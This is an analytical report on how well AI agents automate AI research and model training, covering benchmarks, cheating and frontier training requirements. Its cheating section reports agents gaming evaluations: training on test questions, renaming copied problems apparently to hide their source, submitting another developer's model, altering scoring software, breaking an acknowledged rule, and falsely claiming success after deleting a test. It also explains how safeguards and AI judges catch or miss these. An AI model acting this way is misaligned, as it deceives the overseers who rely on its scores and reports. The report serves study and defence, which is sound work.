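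At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that all the team's models depended on this one collection. It went back to the base model and trained a new line of models on other data. These scored about 55, while the team's best model was near 62, and merging them into the main line lowered the logic score, so the agent dropped them. The team also dropped a second alternative, trained on shorter texts, after one round of experiments.

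The comparison favoured the established recipe because it had already received a day and a half of RL and merging. The new approach scored 55, higher than the 49.7 of Agent 3's first fine-tuned model, so it might have caught up with more work. One round of experiments could not show whether it would have.

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tendencies, so they are likely to try the same thing first. Zhou and colleagues call the lack of different ideas the clearest limit they observed, and suggest that a team of different models might converge less on the same ideas. Different starting points also help to vary the ideas, as in Anthropic's project on weak supervision.

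### Forcing a wider search

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) found the same narrowness in agents that work alone. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and more computing did little to close the gaps. The researchers used a language model to judge which solutions took similar approaches, then mapped the solutions based on those judgments. Each run's solutions tended to stay in one small region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin.

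Their remedy combines forking and flushing. Forking makes four copies of the agent's working files and lets an agent continue from each. Flushing clears the chat history, so the new agents have the files but not the earlier reasoning. After a fixed period, the system keeps only the best of the four. It runs this cycle at the start and again after one third and two thirds of the budget. Each branch gets about 6% of the budget, so the twelve branches use about 72% of it.

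On 13 tasks, with the same total budget for every method, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. In a separate comparison on 11 of the tasks, a single run scored 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57 and the combination 0.71. Flushing needs almost no extra resources, and the gain from it fits a suggestion by Lim and colleagues that recent logs keep an agent from considering whether its strategy is still worth the remaining time.

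None of the 13 tasks involved post-training a language model. The closest was designing a very small image classifier, where fork-and-flush scored 0.572 and the best of four runs scored 0.560, a negligible difference. The method might also need changes for RL, because 6% of a ten-hour budget is 36 minutes, and an RL run that needs hours to show a benefit would probably lose to a quick round of SFT.

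### Where agents beat experts

The best evidence that agents can choose experiments well comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight unpublished research tasks in areas such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code. Human participants use the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill matter little.

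Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to read the relevant literature beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline for the models. If that attempt took 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model reached the same score in 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

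Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one. But the standard was demanding, because it compared the model's average over several attempts with the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The logs show some of the same weaknesses seen in PostTrainBench. Once older models such as OpenAI's o1 had a working solution, they typically spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea partway through an experiment, and rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The best human experts measured the random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

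Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it labeled none as inventing a method. The human submissions had no invented methods either, and 72% of them combined known components. The models' attempts with higher multipliers were more likely to combine or modify methods, while most with low multipliers only tuned a standard recipe. This supports the view that trying different approaches matters, although stronger models may simply do more things well.

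Another experiment tests reasoning more cleanly than the token counts from Lim and colleagues. The researchers made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

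The advantage over experts may also depend on having a good way to score attempts. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation questions on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts also never had to work without this information, so they might have done worse too.

### Judging a next step or a proposal

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models make a smaller decision, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It gave the models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and that of Claude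 Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, better 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had erred, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement overall. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Mythos Preview would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers erred at more than two thirds of such moments. This comparison slightly understates the model's judgement, since proposing the same good step as the researcher would not count as a win. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the same test is the more reliable finding.

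Choosing which project to start seems harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score and a confident judgement. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

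These labels are opinions, and nobody tested the proposals to see which worked. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so part of its difficulty may be comparing two answers to the same question.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including planning research projects and running pilot experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key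 finding about the models it was testing.

The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

### Why these results can all hold

The age of the models is part of the explanation. Lim and colleagues ran their controlled tests on Opus 4.6 because newer models gave highly variable results or trained on test questions. In *TasteVal*, the slightly older Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 on four tasks, far below the experts. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 on all eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed the experts. Models may also have become less reluctant to change strategy over the same period, but Fable 5.1's habits and Epoch AI's November results suggest that some reluctance remains.

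The tests also involve different decisions. In *TasteVal*, the model gets a reliable score soon after each experiment, so a poor choice wastes little time and the model can correct it. Replacing SFT with RL means abandoning a method that works for one that may take hours to show any benefit. A research proposal has no score. Agents seem to do best when feedback is quick and clear, which would explain why the same generation of models can beat experts at designing experiments but do barely better than chance at choosing proposals.

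The division of labour in *TasteVal*, which spares the model from reading pages of code and error messages, probably helped little. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as with a separate coding agent.

Finally, Lim and colleagues compared agents with a better result they knew was achievable, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared agents with people. An agent can search too narrowly and still be more efficient than an expert who does the same. People also become attached to their first idea, but nobody has counted how often experts change strategy under the same conditions as the agents.

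Repeating the restarted runs with Opus 5.5 would show whether a newer model changes course without being told. Until then, people who run such agents can schedule a few points when the agent spends part of its remaining budget on a different method. They should name the method, since just asking Opus 4.6 to reconsider did not work.

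## Cheating and mistaken measurements

An agent uses the scores of its earlier models to decide what to try next, and people judge the agent by the same scores. A reported improvement can be false because the agent cheated by raising the score in a way the rules forbid, or because it followed every rule but mistook luck for progress. The two problems need different remedies, although some cases are hard to classify.

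### Broken rules on PostTrainBench

When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, PostTrainBench's AI judge flagged five of them a total of 23 times for contamination (test material in the training data).

The simplest violation was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 GPQA questions, repeating each one ten times. Other agents copied test questions into their own scripts and labelled them as synthetic data. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied HumanEval problems but kept the logic and the test cases, apparently to hide where the problems came from. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training examples for those failures.

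Kimi K2.5 submitted a model it hadn't trained, Alibaba's finished Qwen3-1.7B, after its own attempts had produced only garbage. It said so in a comment in its script. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent in Codex had altered the evaluation software to inflate its score.

In 84 runs, Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags. Eight of them were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge rejected two thirds of its HumanEval runs. A rejected run gets the base model's score, which may explain why Opus 4.6 averaged less on HumanEval than base models with a few examples in the prompt.

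Rank and colleagues' data don't really support the link they see between ability and cheating. They base it on Opus 4.6, which was the best agent and also broke the rules most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5, one of the weaker agents, broke the rules on four different tests in 28 runs, a rate of at least 14%, the same as Opus 4.6's.

### Cheating or misunderstanding

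Some of these violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL has a section named "train" that contains the test questions, so an agent has some reason to think it is allowed to train on them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did, with violations on three of the four base models. Its well-known 89% on BFCL came from the same test, so that result is valid only if the judge was right to clear the run.

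GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke a rule it had acknowledged earlier. The creative-writing test needs access to an OpenAI model for scoring, and the instructions forbade using that model for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to use the model to generate training data. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. If so, repeating the rules during the run might have prevented the violation.

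Opus 4.6 once used a public coding dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval. Such contamination is easy to cause by accident and hard to notice afterwards. It affects the score in the same way whether or not the agent intended it, so evaluators have to guard against it even when they trust the agent.

### How reliable the judge is

The judge in the March experiments was another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex. It read the code from each run and checked whether the training data included test material and whether the agent being judged had fine-tuned only the assigned model. Its instructions were to treat data as forbidden if its overlap with the test was unclear. Neither check covered misuse of the scoring model.

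Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed violations or flagged runs that had none. Several agents described the violation in a comment, which made it easy to detect. Violations without such comments would be harder to catch, so the true number could well be higher than 23.

Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting this behaviour. Efroni instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect whether the agent used one. Terminal Bench consists of general computer tasks, but the idea could be adapted to training. For example, the organisers could leave a copy of the test, with a few deliberately wrong answers, where the agent could access it. A trained model that repeated those errors would almost certainly have learned from the copy.

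### Cheating by newer models

The problem continued after the March tests. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 over Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because these newer models either gave erratic results or contaminated their data. The choice is surprising, since one of the three tests was HumanEval, on which Opus 4.6 had received most of its flags. The amount of cheating seems to depend heavily on the instructions and set-up, as well as on the model.

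The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

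| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Scores vary widely, but small differences mean little. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between Astra and the two Claude models.

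These scenarios are also not training tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it is weak evidence of whether the same agent would train on test questions when the model it is training does not improve. A low rate in Gray Swan's test is a reason for some optimism about Astra, but nobody appears to have tested Astra for cheating in model training.

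Agents can also describe their work falsely. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. It knew about the deletion, because its private reasoning mentioned it. These were ordinary programming sessions, but someone who reads only an agent's summary of a training campaign could be misled in the same way.

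### Keeping the best of many scores

An honest agent can still overstate its progress if it tries many models and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it trains n models that are all equally good and scores each once. Each score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will usually belong to a model with a lucky error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess over the true value is approximately

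excess ≈ σ √(2 ln n).

This approximation is too high when n is small, so the table also gives more exact values.

For a model that answers a share p of m questions correctly, σ is at most about √(p(1 − p)/m). On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, this limit is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 164) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, for a model with p = 0.35. The real figure is somewhat lower, because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time.

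| Equal models tried | √(2 ln n) | More exact multiple of σ | Expected excess if σ = 3.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| 14 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 9.3 |

An agent that tried 14 equally good models with a true score of 35% could therefore expect the highest measured score to be about 41%, even though none of its changes had helped. Fourteen is realistic, since the PostTrainBench attempts that Lim and colleagues analysed averaged 13.8 evaluations each. The excess in those attempts was probably smaller, because some models were clearly worse than others and luck affects which model scores highest only among those of similar quality.

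The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts but in proportion to σ. Going from 14 models to 100 adds only three points here, while a test with four times as many questions would halve every figure in the last column.

### The effect in a real campaign

The Athanor agents noticed this problem in their own records and began re-testing their best models on the second day. Of the 23, 19 had a first score above the average of their later ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a result this lopsided would have only a 0.3% chance of occurring if the first scores had not been inflated.

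The average excess of 0.4 points (the largest was 1.1) is much smaller than in the HumanEval example, partly because lucky and unlucky errors tend to cancel out when the score is averaged over six tasks. It was still large enough to affect the comparison with the official release, which scored 66.4. The highest single score in the campaign, 66.9, beat that, but the submitted model's average of 66.1 did not.

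The 0.4 points also reflect only part of the luck in a model's score. A model can be lucky in the answers it happens to produce or in the questions the test happens to ask. Scoring it again on the same questions reveals only the first kind of luck, and detecting the second requires different questions. On five of the six tasks, rescoring reveals little even of the first kind, because the model always picked its most probable next token, which makes its answers nearly the same each time.

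### What each safeguard catches

Zhou and colleagues used four main safeguards against cheating and error: a frozen evaluator (a scoring program that the agents can't change), the removal of test questions from the training data, repeated scoring with different random seeds, and a hidden suite of tests. The table shows which faults each can be expected to catch.

| Fault | Frozen evaluator | Question removal | Repeated seeds | Hidden suite |
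|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scoring program | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training on copied test questions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on reworded test questions | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Luck in one set of answers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Luck in the choice of questions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Submitting someone else's model | No | No | No | No |

**Frozen evaluator.** The scoring program ran outside the agents' sandboxes and returned only the scores and the marked answers. This is safer than PostTrainBench's setup, where the scoring script is in the agent's working folder and the agent is told not to edit it. An agent can sometimes influence a script without editing it. In one PostTrainBench run, Gemini 3 Pro trained its model with the wrong conversation template, then changed the model type in the configuration file so that the unedited script would choose the template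 the agent wanted. The agent mentioned this in its final message, which suggests it saw the change as a legitimate fix.

**Removal of test questions.** The rule described earlier deletes a row of training data if it contains at least half of a test question's 13-word sequences. A 40-word question has 28 such sequences. Changing one word in a copied question breaks at most 13 of them, so the rule still deletes the row. Changing two well-spaced words can break 26, which leaves the row in the data. The rule also doesn't cover questions shorter than 13 words. It works well against the accidental copies that are common in public datasets, but it won't reliably stop an agent that rewrites questions on purpose.

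**Repeated seeds.** Averaging k independent evaluations divides the random part of the error by √k, so four evaluations halve it. If the agent picked a model because of its first score, that score is likely to be too high and should not count towards the average. Repetition is worthwhile mainly for the few best candidates, and the Athanor agents used it that way.

A **hidden suite** of new questions tests whether the model has learned the ability or only the answers. The Athanor agents made one of their best improvements by reading wrong answers, but Opus 4.6 contaminated its data on PostTrainBench by doing something similar. A hidden suite distinguishes the two cases, because a repair should raise the score on unseen questions only if it teaches a general skill. In the Athanor campaign, the submitted model closed 99% of the gap to the official release on the visible suite and 97% on the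 hidden one, so luck and excessive tuning can explain little of its gain.

Keeping the second suite secret mattered because its questions came largely from public tests, and an agent that knew which ones could have prepared for them. The filter also removed the hidden questions from the training data, in case a public dataset contained them. Zhou and colleagues decided before the campaign to choose the final model by its visible score. If they had chosen by hidden score, the hidden suite would have become another noisy test to select on.

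None of the four safeguards would catch Kimi K2.5's substitution, because a finished model from another developer also does well on unseen questions. The Athanor agents could not download other models, and the system recorded which job produced each checkpoint and which earlier checkpoints it came from. If that record is complete, anyone who doubts a result can trace the submitted weights back to the base model without having to judge the agent's intentions.

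## What a frontier training run would still require

The Athanor campaign is probably the best-documented case of agents training a model by themselves, but the model was small. A frontier training run, the full training of a model meant to be among the most capable in the world, takes roughly 90,000 times as much computation. It also has to be done differently, because no developer can afford to repeat it dozens of times and keep the best result.

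### The difference in computation

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision commonly used for training, so

operations ≤ GPU-hours × 3,600 × 10¹⁵.

Athanor's jobs used 3,086 GPU-hours, enough for at most 1.1 × 10²² floating-point operations. The true figure is lower because Zhou and colleagues report that the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available hours, and generating text uses a GPU's arithmetic units much less efficiently than training does.

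At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so 10²⁷ operations is a reasonable and perhaps low estimate for a frontier run in late 2026. The leading developers rarely publish their compute, so more exact figures are seldom available.

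| Work | GPU-hours | Operations, at most | Factor needed to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute experiment in autoresearch | 0.08 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 billion |
| One PostTrainBench attempt | 10 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 28 million |
| Steps that led to Athanor's final model | 640 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 430,000 |
| All Athanor jobs | 3,086 | 1.1 × 10²² | 90,000 |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun campaign in May | 14,000 | 5 × 10²² | 20,000 |

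The computation in the last row is larger than Athanor's, but Prime Intellect's agents spread it over about 10,000 separate runs. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, the computation used in frontier runs takes about seven years to grow 90,000-fold.

The Athanor agents also started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so pretraining a model with 4 billion weights on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations. That is more than 20 times the upper limit for the whole campaign.

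Large runs typically don't reach a chip's full speed. If they manage 40% of it, 100,000 H100s would need

10²⁷ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 289 days. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later. A 10²⁷ run therefore needs more hardware than that. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, the New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic use, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could finish in 41 days if it did nothing else.

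At the $3.49 per GPU-hour that Zhou and colleagues used, the run would cost $2.4 billion. Companies with their own newer chips pay much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, which count only the run's share of hardware and energy costs. By these estimates, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

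### Testing a plan on smaller models

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days in March. If each five-minute run took 100 days instead, 700 in a row would take about 190 years.

Developers instead train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The small runs supply the values of E, A and α. Most of the difficulty is in α, which determines how quickly a recipe improves as the run gets bigger.

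In an invented example, recipe A has α = 0.050, and recipe B starts slightly worse but has α = 0.055. The table shows each recipe's loss above E.

| Compute | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 1.040 |
| 10²² | 0.794 | 0.807 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.447 | 0.429 |

Recipe A has a lower loss than the other recipe in every test below about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, but a higher loss in the full-size run. An agent that keeps whatever scores best in small tests, as in autoresearch, would pick A. A more careful agent would estimate α for both recipes, but it would have to do so very accurately. When extrapolating from 10²² to 10²⁷ operations, an error of 0.005 in α changes the predicted loss above E by 6%, more than the 4% difference between the recipes at full size.

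Larger tests shorten the extrapolation, but a test at 1% of full size takes 10²⁵ operations. That is about 900 times the limit for the Athanor campaign and would cost around $24 million at rental prices. A test of this size would be far larger than anything agents have publicly done alone.

The curve also holds only for a fixed training procedure. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody knows a stable law relating post-training compute to performance when the procedure changes, which is what a team planning a new model wants to do. They add that two models with similar pretraining losses can perform differently on real tasks. The agent-designed method that failed to carry over to Anthropic's production training is a small example of the same problem.

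The closest public work on this skill is *AutoLLMResearch* (2026), which trains an agent to learn from experiments that use little compute and then choose settings for ones that use much more. It covers model architecture, pretraining settings, GRPO settings and data mixture. Running a real experiment for every choice would be far too slow, so the training environment looks up the results of past experiments. The agent therefore gets its reward immediately and can practise thousands of times.

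The paper reports strong extrapolation from cheap settings to expensive ones. Using stored results is a sensible way to teach this skill, but they exist only for model sizes that someone has already trained. A frontier run often exceeds those sizes, and the agent can then check its answer only by paying for the run.

### How size changes the work

**Feedback.** In the Athanor campaign, the agents requested 255 full evaluations and got results within hours. In a frontier run, the loss is visible from the first minutes, so whoever watches it can quickly catch a crash or a sudden jump. But finding out whether the model is good takes weeks or months, and usually some post-training.

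OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows that experienced people can misjudge this too. The model was widely seen as disappointing when it came out in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A training run can produce a disappointing model even when the hardware and code work correctly.

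**Hardware failures.** When the computing platform took back an Athanor machine, the outage lasted 11 to 69 minutes and the other three agents kept working. In a large pretraining run, all the GPUs work on the same update, so one failure can stop the whole run. Suppose each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then have a failure every half hour on average. If the run went back to its last checkpoint after each failure, and checkpoints were ten minutes apart, it would lose an average of five minutes' work per half hour, or about 17%, plus restart time.

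Engineers avoid most of that loss by keeping spare machines ready, saving checkpoints more often and writing software that can continue without the failed part. They also have to find GPUs that return wrong numbers without crashing. Epoch AI lists keeping a large cluster healthy and monitoring runs as separate categories of research tasks. An agent that reads loss curves well may have no experience with the hardware work.

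A frontier training run would still require combining the work of many teams. In the process OpenAI describes, researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test the improvements at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Changes that each help alone can also interfere with each other, and ten changes form 45 pairs, far too many to test at a useful scale.

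Some pretraining mistakes, such as leaving test questions in the corpus, can't be reliably undone without retraining. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects and a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. The agents described so far have mostly done work like the fine-tuning.

A mistake in a frontier training run can waste millions of dollars. If a run costs $500 million and lasts 100 days, each day costs $5 million, more than 400 times the budget of the entire Athanor campaign. Suppose the loss starts rising on day 60. Going back to a checkpoint from two days earlier wastes $10 million, while carrying on could waste much more if the model doesn't recover. An agent training a small model would try both and compare, but in a frontier run somebody has to decide from a few graphs and their memory of earlier runs.

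### What agents have shown at each step

As of early December 2026, no agent is publicly known to have carried out a large pretraining run from start to finish. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote "we are not there yet" about a system that designs and develops its own successor, and OpenAI is still working towards its automated researcher. Agents have done many of the separate steps, though mostly on a small scale.

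| Step | What agents have publicly shown | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | Not shown | High-level planning was a minimal share of agents' text at OpenAI |
| Scaling tests | Not shown for a large run | The agent in *AutoLLMResearch* worked from stored results |
| Data | Alone, for post-training a small model | The Athanor agents built mixtures from datasets that people had already filtered |
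| Launch | Alone, with up to 32 GPUs | METR's speedrun agents had 32 GPUs each |
| Monitoring | Often alone, on runs of undisclosed size | OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time |
| Recovery | With supervision | Claude found the cause of crashes in tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs after an engineer gave it access |
| Post-training | Alone on a small model, with supervision on part of a commercial one | The Athanor campaign, and Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 |
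| Release decision | Not shown | People at OpenAI decide whether to deploy |

"Alone" overstates what agents did in several of these rows, because people had built the job system, the scoring or the cleaned data. Doing each step separately is also easier than doing all of them in order. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the eight steps right, it would get all eight right 43% of the time. The steps are not independent, though, since a poor plan makes every later step harder.

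Companies may have gone further than they have published. But METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain quite uncertain. The unpublished evidence therefore may not settle the question either way.

### Engineering or judgement

People disagree about what kind of gap this evidence leaves. Some argue that it is mostly engineering, and that agents are already good at engineering. Anthropic, which makes a version of this argument, counts overseeing a model's training as engineering. It says the field rarely advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

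Another argument for this view is that the first frontier run under an agent's control would not need a new recipe. A company could give the agent the complete records of its last run, including the code, logs, scaling curves and notes on every failure, and ask it to repeat the run with more compute and newer data. Those records may contain much of what looks like judgement from outside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives the view some support, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year.

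The opposing view is that making good decisions with scarce, late feedback is a different skill, which practice on small models doesn't teach. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is of little use for judging how well agents make decisions that have none. Agents' reluctance to change strategy does fairly little harm in a run that lasts an hour, but it could be ruinous in one that lasts three months.

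A company makes perhaps a few frontier runs a year, which is also far too few to train an agent for the job with reinforcement learning. The company would have to train the agent on smaller runs or stored results and hope that the skill transfers to frontier runs.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's weakness in choosing goals is the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can close it. But it also suggests that models may eventually acquire research judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes. That is possible, but research judgement takes longer to check than an explanation of a joke, which people can assess in seconds.

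The engineering view seems right about launch, monitoring and recovery, because these tasks produce logs and error messages and agents already handle them on a smaller scale. Cluster failures would be harder, but they happen so often in a large run that an agent would get plenty of practice. The judgement view is more convincing about planning, scaling tests and deciding whether to abandon a troubled run, because those decisions are few and their results come late. There is little evidence on whether agents can make them well, and nobody has published a test in which an agent had to get a large run right the first time.

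For such a test, an agent could plan and carry out a single pretraining run of 10²³ operations, with a fixed allowance for small trials and no second attempt. On rented hardware running at 40% of full speed, the main run would cost only about $240,000. At much lower cost, a developer could have an agent record its recommendation at every major decision in a real frontier run, before the people in charge decide. After a few runs, the developer could compare the two sets of choices.

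### Who would grant the compute and permissions

An agent that could do all of this would still need permission from an organisation with enough computing power for a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the New Carlisle site alone cost about $35 billion.

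Much of the operating supply of AI chips is outside the leading developers' clusters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. But a frontier run needs a very large number of chips working together for months, and a cloud provider would be unlikely to sign a contract that large without knowing which people or company were behind it. In practice, only a handful of firms could have an agent carry out such a run.

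Inside such a firm, the agent would need permission to read the company's most secret code and data, take GPUs from other projects, alter a job that is already running, and write to where the final weights are stored. Many research agents can already submit small jobs, but letting one commit most of a company's cluster for two months is a much bigger step. Anyone who can alter the weights during training can also damage or tamper with the model.

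OpenAI's restrictions on training in July and August suggest that agents may be able to run frontier training before they are allowed to. The company limited Astra in August because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required it to run in more secure research environments. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An agent skilled enough to run a frontier cluster would probably also have dangerous hacking skills, so the agents best suited to the work could face the tightest restrictions.

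However, a company that loses days to approvals has a good reason to remove them. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of Athanor, which required an approval for each experiment, held stronger agents back more than they helped. But this argument applies mainly to the hundreds of small jobs in a research campaign. A frontier run has only a few major decisions, such as committing the cluster, changing the plan halfway and releasing the model. Having a person make them would add only a few hours to a run that lasts months, so a company could delegate nearly all the work to agents and still have little reason to delegate these decisions.

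## Measured trends and how they are extrapolated

No published test measures how close agents are to running frontier training, so anyone projecting when they will do it has to extrapolate from a related measure. Most of these measures have short records. PostTrainBench's best score has risen by about ten points since March, and the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but neither record covers much more than a year.

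Forecasters usually extrapolate the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate, normally 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, with data going back to 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

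### Timing the tasks and fitting the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours. Where no reliable timings exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

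These people have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time.

The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve can be written as

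p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of k. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/k).

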